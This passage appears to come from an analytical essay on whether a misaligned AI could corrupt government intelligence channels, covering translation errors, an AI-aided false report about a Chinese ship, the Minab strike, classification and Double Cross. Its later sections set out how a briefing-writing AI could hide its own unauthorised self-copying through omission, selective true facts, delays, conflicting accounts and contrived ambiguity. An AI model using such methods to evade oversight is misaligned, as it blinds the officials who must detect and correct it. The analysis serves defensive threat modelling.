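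Losses add up along this chain. If transcription, translation, summary and drafting each preserve the officer's "might" 95 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, the word survives in 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent, of reports. Nearly one in five therefore presents a possibility as a plan. Later steps can sometimes correct an invented detail by comparing it with other evidence, but they can't restore a qualification that never reached them. Some models turn foreign speech directly into English text, which leaves no transcript for a linguist to inspect. The service usually keeps the recording, but someone would need a reason to doubt the report before going back to it.

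### Checking a translation without the language

Early translation software often produced broken sentences, which gave readers reason to distrust it. Current systems write fluently even when they are wrong. A reader who doesn't know the original language can still notice a contradiction or an absurd claim, but may not notice that the software dropped a sentence, because the remaining text may read well without it.

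One common check is to translate the English back into the original language and compare the result with the original text. This can miss mistranslations. The Russian word *raketa*, for example, can mean either a missile or a space rocket. If a model translates a message about a space launch and writes "missile", translating "missile" back gives *raketa*, so the two Russian texts match even though the English is wrong. Omissions should be easier to catch, since a sentence missing from the English will also be missing from the new Russian text. However, even a good translation rarely comes back word for word, so someone has to judge which differences matter. If the same model does the comparison, it may overlook the omission again.

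Models have not been especially good at noticing gaps. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave language models a text and a copy with some parts removed, and asked what was missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the strongest models, scored 69.6 per cent on a measure that combines how many of the gaps a model finds with how many of its answers are right. Both texts were in the same language, so the task was easier than comparing a translation with its original.

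Error rates also vary widely between languages. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (Guerreiro et al., 2023) tested models on more than 100 language pairs and found that they invented text most often when working with languages that had little training data and when translating out of English. American and British services mostly translate into English, which helps them. But they also tend to have few linguists for the languages with little training data, so few people can check the translations most likely to contain invented text.

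Newer models have since replaced all the ones in these experiments and probably do better. The figures show what kinds of error to expect, not current error rates.

A service can estimate its own error rate by asking linguists to retranslate a random sample. If they check 300 messages and find no serious omission, the service can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 messages contain one. This is useful for ordinary errors and takes less work than translating everything twice, but it offers much less protection against a misaligned system that alters one message in a million. A random sample of 300 from those million messages would have a 0.03 per cent chance of including the altered one. Linguists would do better to concentrate on the most important messages, but they may be relying on software to identify them.

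None of this makes a service worse off than it would be without machine translation, because a message that nobody translates gives no warning. Translation may matter less in a conflict with AI than in a conventional war. If the hostile system runs in an American data centre, much of the evidence against it will be in English or in computer logs. Translation would matter more if the first signs appeared abroad, such as in the communications of a foreign laboratory that had lost control of a model. Summaries and searches matter in both cases, so the rejoinder depends more on AI in analysis than on AI in translation.

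### What the services have adopted

American intelligence agencies were using AI to analyse documents well before chatbots became popular. Fortune (2024) described a Silicon Valley contractor that collected and analysed unclassified data on Chinese fentanyl trafficking, with results that far exceeded those of human analysts working alone. That year, the Associated Press reported that thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a CIA tool that summarises publicly and commercially available material and answers questions about it.

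The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency analyses satellite imagery for the US government. In June 2025 its director at the time, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said the agency had begun to circulate some AI-generated reports that "no human hands" had touched, according to Breaking Defense. The reports follow a standard template, which limits errors because it leaves the software no room to speculate about an adversary's intentions. But producing them without human involvement also removes the analyst who might have noticed that a routine picture looked odd.

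In *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that CIA Director John Ratcliffe defended moving quickly, saying the agency could not wait for a "risk-free approach" because none exists. Ratcliffe is right that waiting also carries risks, particularly if rival services don't wait. But an agency can correct course only after it notices a mistake, and it is less likely to notice when a tool occasionally leaves out a paragraph than when it crashes or produces obvious nonsense.

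The armed forces have spread similar tools even more widely. In a January 2026 memo, the Pentagon promised to give three million civilian and military personnel access to leading AI models "at all classification levels", according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. American officials also said that tools and safety standards differed across the government. This variation makes oversight harder, but it may limit the harm from a misaligned system, because no single model writes everyone's reports.

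MiGFlug's *China's J-36 Designers Warn Against AI Hallucinations in Combat* (2026) reports that engineers at the institute that designed China's J-20 fighter also published a warning in June 2026 about language models inventing facts. MiGFlug is a company blog and not a strong source. The danger it describes is that a designer who asks a model about a foreign radar may get a precise but invented figure, and then design an aircraft around it.

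These examples show that AI produces some intelligence reports and helps with many others, but there seems to be no public estimate of what share of the reports that reach a president or prime minister depend on it. The evidence for the second premise, that defenders' information channels increasingly depend on AI, is therefore stronger for searching and processing raw material than for the final judgements that leaders read.

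### Delegating the judgement

Two articles from September 2026 in *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's journal, discuss how far this should go. *AI and Expertise*, by a counterintelligence analyst who uses the pen name William Martin, begins with the purpose of intelligence. Decision-makers can't attend a foreign government's meetings or inspect an enemy's missiles, so they delegate their "senses and sense-making" to an intelligence service, which collects information and interprets it in ways they can't.

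On this view, AI adds another link to an already long chain of delegation. Ministers have never been able to check most of what analysts report, and human analysts have misled their superiors by accident and on purpose, as in the Gulf of Tonkin reports. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that AI has broken a previously transparent system.

A minister can call in an analyst, ask where a claim came from and hold that person responsible for it. An analyst who has delegated the reading to a model can vouch only for the parts he or she checked. An analyst who has read 200 intercepts, rather than a summary of them, will also remember details that never made it into the report, and may connect them with something that arrives a month later. Over several years, relying on summaries could weaken the service's ability to judge whether they are any good. Experience with other kinds of automation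 gives some reason to expect this, though how quickly it would happen in intelligence work is uncertain.

William Schlickenmaier, a former CIA senior analyst, is more worried about moving too slowly. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, he argues that generative AI increases the pressure on intelligence services to radically change how they meet their customers' demands. He proposes changes to the craft of intelligence as a whole, and new investments and policies to support them. He warns that without change, the American intelligence community could become obsolete "before it knows it".

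That argument rests on competition. If a rival can turn intercepts into decisions within minutes, a service that takes two days may produce excellent reports too late to be used. This gives services a strong reason to adopt AI, but it leaves open how accurate the faster reports will be. The same pressure will probably make the rejoinder's second premise truer over time, since a service that fears obsolescence will struggle to keep slower human methods running alongside the new ones.

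### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that AI had helped to write. The incident became public on 18 September, when CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific, the headquarters for American special forces in that region, asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. According to a CNN description quoted in Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), the chatbot combined publicly available information with secret signals intelligence from government files, and answered that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

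The analyst did not notice that the answer was wrong and used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. The report looked like any other, which apparently made the claim seem sounder than it was, according to Schuler (2026) in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* similarly warns that AI could give leaders false confidence in the information behind nuclear decisions. It argues that governments should therefore examine conventional sensors and intelligence systems as well as nuclear command systems.

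Commanders treated the report as accurate and began to prepare an interception. All the details of what happened next come from anonymous sources, and CNN did not have the same number of sources for each. The long extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) shows how many people support each claim:

| Claim | Anonymous sources |
|---|---|
| The military made plans to intercept the ship | Four |
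| Armed personnel were preparing to board it | Two of them |
| Military aircraft were in the air | One of those two, and one other |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One |

Shortly before the planned operation, officials looked more closely at the report. They discovered that the analyst had used an AI chatbot to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They stopped the operation before anyone boarded the ship, which continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

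CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) notes that CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon gave CNN no comment, and that US Central Command did not immediately answer a request for one. The claim that the incident "almost started a war" is one person's opinion. Boarding the ship would probably have caused a diplomatic crisis, but China might have only protested.

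It is also unclear what kind of mistake the chatbot made. The Maritime Executive calls it a hallucination, meaning that the model made up the answer. But the model could also have misread an ambiguous cargo description or linked an intercept to the wrong ship, and a tired human analyst could have done either. If the model invented the components, a reader could have caught the error by asking for the document that mentioned them, whereas catching a misreading would have required someone to read the document properly.

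News outlets distorted the story as they passed it on. CNN wrote that officials had examined an analyst's report and found that AI had helped to generate it, but The Jerusalem Post wrote that an analyst had made the discovery. The Post also attributed the claim about aircraft to "the two other sources". This makes the evidence look more independent than it was, because one of CNN's sources had vouched for both the aircraft and the boarding party. Feng attributes the "entirely false" remark to more than one of CNN's sources, although only one person made it. Readers can catch these errors because CNN's wording is public, but most readers of an intelligence report can't see the intercepts behind it.

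Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the state-run Global Times, where Feng's article appeared, that services should keep to the traditional practice of checking information against several sources. This is good advice, but the false report might have seemed to meet that standard already, because the chatbot had drawn on both public information and secret intercepts. A reader could easily have assumed that each confirmed the other, when the chatbot had made the connection between them. To check that connection, somebody had to look at the two sets of material separately, which is roughly what officials did at the last moment.

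Nothing in the public accounts suggests that the chatbot was misaligned or had been tampered with. The incident shows an error, so it gives the rejoinder only limited support. A false statement from an AI system passed through an analyst, a standard report and a command staff, and nearly caused an armed boarding. A deliberate falsehood could have taken the same route. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before, and Schuler reports that the military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI output.

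The incident also gives some support to the other side, because people caught the mistake in time. They still had the underlying intelligence, could interpret it, and had the authority to stop the operation. This safeguard should work again if a rule requires officials to review the evidence before any boarding, but it might not if they looked only because one officer happened to be suspicious. The published retellings give no reason for the closer look.

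Either way, officials had a strong reason to check because they might have to board a Chinese ship. If the chatbot had made the opposite mistake and described real weapons components as machine parts, no aircraft would have taken off, and the analyst might never have written a report for anyone to question.

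## Routing, priority and access to messages

A correct report is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it in time. People often call this routing, and it involves three separate jobs: moving data across a network, deciding what is urgent and who should see it first, and deciding who has permission to read it. AI has taken over much more of some of these jobs than of others.

### Moving the data

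A network cuts a message into packets, small blocks of data that each carry a destination address. Computers called routers look up the address in a table and pass the packet to the next router. They build these tables by exchanging information under fixed protocols, which don't need machine learning. One common method gives each link a number and picks the path with the lowest total. If a satellite link is assigned 10 and a ground route has two links assigned 3 and 4, packets take the ground route, because its total is 7. If a ground link fails, the routers recalculate and use the satellite.

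Commercial telecoms companies mostly use AI outside the routers, to forecast traffic, spot failing equipment, adjust antennas and switch off idle transmitters at night. Some operators also let software propose or make changes to network settings, where a mistake can spread widely. In July 2022, during a round of network changes, staff at the Canadian operator Rogers deleted a filter from a router's settings. The resulting flood of routing data cut off more than 12 million customers, some of whom could not reach emergency services. A review for the Canadian regulator found that an algorithm had lowered that round's risk rating from high to low because earlier rounds had gone well.

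Military networks use similar protocols, though jamming and moving vehicles make their links less reliable. Armed forces are experimenting with software that learns which radio or satellite link to use, but there is little public information about how much of it is in service.

A misaligned system that controlled router settings could cut off a government's network access, but an outage on that scale would be easy to notice. Singling out one message by its contents is harder, because encryption hides those contents from routers. A packet's address, size and timing remain visible, so software could still delay all traffic to a particular office.

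### Deciding what is urgent

American military messages traditionally carry one of four labels: routine, priority, immediate or flash. The sender judges how urgent a message is and chooses its label, and the network follows a fixed rule that sends flash messages first.

This works when people write the messages and there are not too many of them, but not in a security operations centre, where staff watch an organisation's computers for intruders. Fixed rules there raise an alert when, for example, somebody enters five wrong passwords in a minute. Machine-learning models also flag behaviour that is unusual for a given user. Other software then merges duplicates and scores the remaining alerts. Newer products use language models to investigate alerts and close those that look harmless.

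Suppose a centre receives 10,000 alerts a day and has ten analysts, who each spend eight hours a day on alerts and need 15 minutes for each one. Together they can examine 320 a day. The other 97 per cent are either handled by software or ignored, and using software is probably better. But analysts normally record a verdict only on the alerts they open. If the software wrongly closes one kind of alert, nobody produces the examples needed to correct the error, and the software's measured accuracy may stay high.

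For the rejoinder, this is probably the most important use of AI in routing. If an AI system copied itself out of a laboratory, the first sign might well be an odd login or a large data transfer, which would appear as an alert in a queue like this one.

Commanders also use AI to rank targets. According to Klare, users of the Maven Smart System can list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. Commanders can choose a target lower on the list, but the ranking affects which ones they consider when time is short.

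### Deciding who may read it

A classified American document carries a level, such as Secret or Top Secret, and sometimes further restrictions. A computer that controls access opens the document only if the reader's clearance is at least as high as that level and the reader has every extra permission the restrictions require. The computer applies this fixed rule even if the document is labeled incorrectly.

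The Pentagon plans to use AI for classification labels. On 5 October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial to start within six months, according to *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026). The trial will use the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools that the Air Force developed. If the trial succeeds, ACME will become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for the department's original classification decisions, which first determine how secret something is. Until now, specially designated officials have made those decisions. Feinberg's wording leaves some doubt about whether ACME would make them itself or record them and guide the officials. The Pentagon did not immediately say which AI models it would use.

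The plan is understandable because the existing process works badly. In a public notice in August, the military described hundreds of officials using archaic programs, with high error rates and frequent over-classification. It also has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Lawrence that automation could reduce mislabelling and help information reach allies. He said most of the information probably isn't sensitive enough for a mistake to matter much. But he warned that AI might misclassify material faster than people do, and that an adversary could piece together a secret from many harmless-looking releases. An error rate of one in a thousand would leave about 140,000 pages of the backlog mislabelled.

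Classifying a warning too high is worse than classifying it too low, though public discussion of classification errors tends to focus on leaks. A label that is too high keeps the report from most of the people who need it, and they can't object because they don't know it exists. Over-classifying a report is a less reliable way to hide it than deleting it, because the document remains intact and anyone with the right clearance can challenge the label. But it is also much less suspicious, since officials routinely over-classify documents.

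Software may also be helping to decide what allies see. CSIS lists "machine-assisted disclosure" among the functions of the Maven Smart System, and in military usage, disclosure usually means releasing information to foreign partners.

### What cryptography guarantees

Armed forces and banks protect messages with cryptography. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A digital signature lets the recipient check which key signed the message and whether anyone has changed it since.

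A toy version of RSA, a widely used method, shows how a signature works. The sender publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. To sign the message "4", the sender raises 4 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder:

4⁷ = 16,384 = 496 × 33 + 16

The signature is 16. Anyone can check it by cubing 16 and dividing by 33:

16³ = 4,096 = 124 × 33 + 4

The remainder is 4, which matches the message. If somebody changed the message to "5" on the way, the check would still give 4 and expose the change. With numbers this small, anyone could work out the secret 7, so real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long. They also sign a short digest of the message instead of the message itself.

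A valid signature reliably shows that some person or program used the secret key, but not that the content is true. A signature made by a thief who copied the key, or by an AI system with permission to sign reports, is just as valid. The false report about the Chinese ship could have carried a valid signature at every step.

Nor does a signature show that a message arrived promptly or that no others are missing. Suppose a minister receives four signed messages from the company that runs the national power grid:

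| Sent | Reaches the minister | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 16:00 | Monday 16:05 | Exercise tomorrow from 09:00: expect reports that northern power stations have shut down |
| Tuesday 08:30 | Tuesday 13:00 | Today's exercise, announced Monday, is cancelled |
| Tuesday 09:40 | Tuesday 09:41 | Two northern power stations have shut down |
| Tuesday 10:15 | Tuesday 10:16 | A third northern power station has shut down |

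All four messages are genuine, accurate and unaltered. But the minister reads about the shutdowns before seeing the cancellation notice and assumes they are part of the exercise, so the government loses more than three hours. The notice could have been delayed without malice, for example if triage software marked it as routine because notices about exercises usually are.

Senders can narrow this gap. A signed time would reveal the delay, but only once the late message arrived. Serial numbers would help more, because a minister who had received messages 1 and 3 could have seen at 09:41 that number 2 was missing. But serial numbers work best when one sender writes directly to one reader. If software selects 30 items a day for the minister from thousands of senders, numbers will be missing all the time, and their absence won't indicate a problem.

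Encryption keeps a message's contents from systems that only carry it, but software that ranks or classifies messages has to read them. Defenders must therefore give that software the unencrypted text, which also lets it treat messages differently depending on their contents.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The evidence points to an American strike meant for a neighbouring base. Someone in American intelligence had noticed years earlier that the site had changed.

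Counts of the dead differ. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths, of 168 children and 14 adults, according to Cohen in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report from July. Air Force Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, gives a total of at least 168, more than 100 of them under 12. The figure 168 is thus used for both the children and the total, which suggests that somebody confused the two. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, gives a total of at least 165, and Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* gives at least 175. The Decoder's estimate of 120 covers only children.

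The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that a wall went up between the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had a website and social media accounts. A Washington Post reporter pointed out that its murals had been visible on Google Earth for at least eight years.

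American target data didn't reflect any of this. According to New York Times reporting that Gizmodo summarises, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had labelled the school a target and passed that label to Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East.

In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them correctly in a digital intelligence tool, The Decoder reports, drawing on the Los Angeles Times. Nobody seems to have suppressed the note, but it could not reach the people choosing targets because the tool had no link to MIDB, the official database that the military uses to develop targets. Staff reviewed the building several times but never updated its MIDB entry. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected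 to MIDB.

On 7 July, CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed more general alerts that intelligence on Iranian targets was badly out of date. The alerts were part of the Pentagon's own platform for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). 袁's *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026), a detailed summary of CNN's report for China's state news agency Xinhua, reports that both MIDB and MARS carried notices that users had to update information on Iranian targets before relying on it.

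Xinhua's summary also describes how the Pentagon's leaders pressed junior officers for targets just before the war and in its first weeks. Staff had little time, so they first updated the entries for missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that most directly threatened American forces. This order made sense for protecting American troops, but it left fixed sites such as the one in Minab until last, and the war began before staff reached many of them. Two of CNN's sources said that commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency".

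These accounts rest on anonymous sources, and by mid-July the Pentagon had not published its inquiry. If they are right, connecting the databases would have delivered the analyst's note but might not have saved the school, because a commander who approves strikes despite a warning about the whole list may also approve them despite a note on one entry. The note would have been harder to dismiss, though, because it would have required a decision about one building that was now a school. The general warning that information might be old applied to a great many targets, most of which were probably still military sites.

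Access to information was part of the problem afterwards. Cohen's sources said Central Command "locked down" what investigators had learned from interviews, so that only a handful of officers could read it, although it might have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes. They also said Central Command and the Pentagon had used classification powers to restrict basic planning details that the armed services normally share. A US official gave a more innocent explanation for the delay in finishing the inquiry, saying the failures went back years and needed further examination. In either case, people restricted the information without the help of an AI system.

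President Donald Trump's statements may be a real example of an early message persisting after it was corrected. On 7 March, he said that Iran had hit the school. Lowell's *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* reports that the claim came from an early American assessment that officials dismissed almost immediately. It isn't clear whether the correction reached Trump late or he preferred the first version.

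### The dispute over AI's part

Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed the deadly school strike in Iran on the people who compile target lists, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Many critics blamed AI within days of the strike. But the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, and the base was a fixed site of the kind that analysts select long before a war. Anonymous officials had also told the New York Times that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause.

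On this view, more AI might have saved the school. Software can compare old and new satellite images of every site on a list, which analysts don't have time to do. Even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. Some targeting experts want an automatic check against services such as Google Maps, with people reviewing whatever it flags.

The opposing argument is about speed. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude model, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Air Force Times describes a machine that will "execute the error with precision" when the people responsible for the data fail. It also reports that in February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's civilian protection centre by about 90 per cent and Central Command's civilian casualty team from ten people to one. Comments by Jack Shanahan, the retired general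 who first led Project Maven, support both sides. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and told Albergotti that relying too heavily on machines could end up "short-circuiting critical human review".

Rough arithmetic supports the critics. If a careful check of one target takes two hours, then 1,000 targets need 2,000 hours, or 250 people working a full day. An army that speeds up its planning but not its checks must either delay strikes or skip checks, and it is unlikely to delay in the first days of a war. The New York Times (2026) notes that information sometimes goes unverified in such conditions. However, Minab had been on American lists for years, so there was plenty of time to check it before AI sped anything up.

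The two explanations are compatible. People put the error into the database and left it there, and AI may have increased the number of old entries that led to strikes in a single day. It is still unclear whether AI did so in Minab. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target, and two weeks later they had received no official explanation. Some early claims about Claude were also too simple. Defense One (2026) points out that Claude was one part of the larger Maven platform, so its presence does not show that it chose the school.

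By November, the argument had widened from one strike to the whole war. Former officials interviewed for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) said that the AI-supported systems had largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them may be unable to keep up.

Minab is weak evidence for the rejoinder's third premise, that a misaligned system could corrupt the information the channels carry, because nothing suggests that any AI system withheld or altered the warning. The case partly supports the other side, since it shows how badly channels can work without AI. A government that rejected AI would keep its unconnected databases and 20-year-old target files.

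But the proposed remedy would also increase the dependence the rejoinder describes. If software checks every target against recent images and public maps, reviewers will spend their time on the entries it flags and will seldom catch what it misses, as with Maven's yellow boxes.

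## How a corrupted channel blinds or misleads

At Minab, an analyst's accurate note never reached the people choosing targets, a failure nobody planned. The rejoinder's third premise is that a misaligned AI system could cause such failures deliberately and choose their timing. There is no documented case of an AI system doing this to a government, so for now the premise rests on theory and on what people have done after taking control of an enemy's information.

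### Deception with and without lies

The National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991), an American review of research on human performance, defines deception broadly as the manipulation of appearances and points out that it doesn't require explicit lying.

Suppose an AI system in a commercial data centre begins running copies of itself without permission, and the building's electricity use doubles overnight. The grid company reports the jump to the government, where software built on the same model condenses hundreds of such reports into a morning briefing. If that software also aimed to protect the copies, it could leave the report out. The briefing would contain no false statement to disprove, and the omission would look like an ordinary misjudgement about what mattered, since a briefing leaves out most of its source material. The grid company's report would still be on file,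 but an official would need a reason to look for it.

Inventing an explanation is riskier. If the briefing falsely said that the operator had announced a test of its cooling equipment, one phone call to the operator could disprove the claim, and the sentence would stay on file as evidence. An invented explanation also has to fit everything its readers already know or learn later.

Selecting true facts avoids most of this risk. The briefing could state that the data centre passed its last inspection, that the operator's twelve other sites are using their normal amount of power, and that consumption across all thirteen has risen by less than 8 per cent. If the sites normally use the same amount of power, doubling one site's use raises the total by a thirteenth, so a fact-checker would approve each statement. To find the deception, someone would have to read the original reports and ask why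 the briefing gave only a total.

A delayed report leaves clearer evidence in its timestamps, unless the software that delayed it also writes them. But ministers can't see that evidence until the report arrives, and by then the copies may be running somewhere else.

The software could also send departments conflicting accounts, for example informing the energy ministry that the data centre has a new customer and the security service that it is testing generators. Each department might accept its own account, but the contradiction would be in writing, and a single conversation between them could reveal it. The method works best where secrecy rules stop officials from comparing what they have read. Accounts that differ only in emphasis would be weak evidence of corruption, because uncorrupted software also tailors its summaries to its readers.

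Finally, a source can leave defenders unable to form any belief. Geist and Blumenthal call this "ambiguity-increasing" deception, and imagine armies using decoys and fake signals to produce sensor data that make no sense to people or machines. A briefing could do something similar by listing a new customer, a faulty meter, a heatwave and a generator test as possible causes, and saying none can be excluded. A report that should have multiplied the odds of trouble by 20 would then barely change them. Few readers would find this suspicious, because careful analysts list alternatives too.

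### What silence is worth

Defenders treat silence from a warning system as information, and they are right to do so if the system is uncorrupted. Suppose an attack is under way on 100 of 10,000 comparable nights. An uncorrupted system raises an alert on 95 per cent of the nights with an attack and gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of the others. A corrupted system suppresses every real warning but lets the false alarms through.

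| | Nights with an attack | Nights without |
|---|---|---|
| Honest system, alert | 95 | 99 |
| Honest system, silence | 5 | 9,801 |
| Corrupted system, alert | 0 | 99 |
| Corrupted system, silence | 100 | 9,801 |

When the honest system is silent, an attack is under way on 5 nights out of 9,806, or about 0.05 per cent. When the corrupted system is silent, the figure is 100 out of 9,901, or about 1 per cent, which is the risk the defenders assumed before consulting any system. A defender who trusts the corrupted system therefore underestimates the danger by a factor of about 20.

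Both probabilities are small, and a government might do nothing in either case. The error matters more when defenders have other grounds for suspicion. If a defector's warning had raised the probability of an attack to 20 per cent, silence from an honest system would rightly lower it to about 1.2 per cent, whereas silence from the corrupted system should leave it at about 20 per cent.

Partial distrust corrects only part of the error. If officials start from the original 1 per cent prior and think there is a one in ten chance that the system is suppressing warnings, its silence should lower their estimate to about 0.15 per cent. That is three times the estimate they would reach if they trusted the system fully, but still much too low if the system is corrupt.

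The system's record might not help defenders decide whether to trust it. About half of the honest system's alerts are real and all of the corrupted system's are false, so defenders would notice the difference over 100 attacks. But nobody has experienced an attempted AI takeover, and until the first one, both systems would produce the same false alarms and silences. Defenders can stage drills, but these help only if the system can't tell them from real attacks.

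### A source with a known bias

A biased source can sway defenders even when they know it is biased. The economics paper *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that such a source can influence a perfectly rational listener who knows exactly how it decides what to report.

Their example is a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants the right verdict. Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Without evidence she would acquit everyone, and with perfect evidence she would convict 30. The prosecutor has to report whatever an investigation finds, but he can choose which tests to run. He picks tests that point to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows this, but a defendant whose test points to guilt is still as likely to be guilty as innocent, so she convicts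 all 60.

The same reasoning applies to a source that wants defenders to stand down. Suppose the probability of an attack is 20 per cent, and defenders mobilise only when it is above 10 per cent. With no information they would always mobilise. Over 90 occasions there are 18 attacks. The source reports "quiet" on all 72 peaceful occasions and during 8 of the attacks, and gives a warning during the other 10. After a "quiet" report, the probability of an attack is 8 in 80, exactly 10 per cent, so the defenders stand down. They do so in 8 of 18 attacks, or about 44 per cent, even though they know the source's rule. If the source hid a ninth attack, the probability after a "quiet" report would rise to 9 in 81, or about 11 per cent, and the defenders would mobilise despite the report.

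For a prior probability p and a mobilisation threshold t, the largest share of attacks that the source can hide is

(1 − p) × t ÷ (p × (1 − t))

as long as p is above t. Halving the threshold to 5 per cent cuts the share from 44 to 21 per cent. If p is below t, defenders stand down without any report, and the source only has to keep quiet. It could then hide every attack, even from defenders who knew that it never gave warnings. Since governments usually consider an attack unlikely, this is probably the more common case.

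In this model, however, the source harms defenders only if they don't know the rule it follows. A threshold of 10 per cent means that they consider a missed attack nine times as bad as a needless mobilisation. If they ignored the source and always mobilised, they would do so needlessly 72 times. If they know the rule and follow the source, they miss 8 attacks, which is equally bad (8 × 9 = 72). But if they believed that the source was honest, it could report "quiet" every time, and they would miss all 18 attacks, which is as bad as 162 needless mobilisations.

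Kamenica and Gentzkow also make assumptions that a real warning system would not satisfy. The source and the listener start with the same probabilities, the listener knows the reporting rule, and a listener who is indifferent between actions chooses the one the source prefers. The defenders' case also assumes that they can receive no other information after the report. Karthik Tadepalli connects the model to persuasive AI in a blog post also called *Bayesian Persuasion*. A commenter on the post objects that defining all possible states of the world, as the mathematics requires, would be practically impossible in most cases.

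The most important assumption is that the source can't distort or hide a result once it has one, which would not hold for a misaligned system that could lie at will. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* relaxes this assumption, using the example of a central bank that sometimes publishes its official report and sometimes whatever message the country's leader prefers, without readers knowing which. In the defenders' case, if the chance of such interference is no more than 44 per cent, the source can still hide 44 per cent of attacks by making its official reporting rule more honest to compensate. Above that, a "quiet" report no longer persuades the defenders, so they mobilise every time. The source can't then hide attacks, but 72 of every 90 mobilisations are needless.

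### Double Cross

British intelligence ran a deception of this sort for years during the Second World War. The security service, MI5, caught German agents in Britain and made many of them report to Germany under British control. In *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945*, a report written for MI5 in 1945, the Oxford historian J. C. Masterman (1972) claimed that Britain "actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country".

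Agents were only one of Germany's six main sources on Britain. The others were aerial photographs, intercepted radio, prisoners of war, neutral embassies, and older knowledge that the Germans checked against newspapers. The British could not control most of these, so reports from the agents they did control had to agree with what the Germans could learn elsewhere. From January 1941 a committee met every week to decide which facts the agents could give away and to keep their stories consistent without making them suspiciously alike. If the Germans told an agent to inspect factories in Wolverhampton, he or a substitute normally went there before he reported back.

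The deception also depended on Britain's isolation. Masterman limits his claim to the period between the fall of France in 1940 and the British army's return there in 1944, during which travellers could legally enter Britain only through Sweden or Portugal. He adds that "secret sources" let the British see that Berlin was receiving the agents' reports and believed them. These sources included decrypted German messages. Without them, the committee would have had to guess whether the deception was working.

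The deception needed patience above all, because agents usually had to report truthfully for a long time before Germany would trust them with anything that mattered. MI5's *Agent GARBO* describes the most successful of them, a Spaniard named Juan Pujol, who invented 27 sub-agents with his case officer, Tomás Harris. Before the Allied landings in North Africa in 1942, one of these invented agents reported a convoy leaving Scotland in Mediterranean camouflage. The report was true, but MI5 timed the letter to arrive too late to be of use. The Germans regretted the delay and called Pujol's reports "magnificent".

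In June 1944, three days after the Allies landed in Normandy, the British double agent GARBO told Berlin that the landings were a diversion and that the main attack would come near Calais. The Allies had invented an army group of 11 divisions that seemed to be waiting in south-east England to carry it out. GARBO learned in late July that he had won the Iron Cross, and according to MI5, Germany kept 21 divisions around Calais through July and August.

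This is MI5's account of its own success, and Hitler had already thought Calais the likeliest target, so the false reports reinforced an existing belief. Masterman observed that German officers' prestige depended on the agents they had recruited, so they helped the deception by defending those agents against doubts from Berlin. In September 1944, MI5 feared that someone was about to expose Pujol and sent him into hiding, but reports from his invented network continued, and the deception stopped because the war ended.

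### Crypto AG

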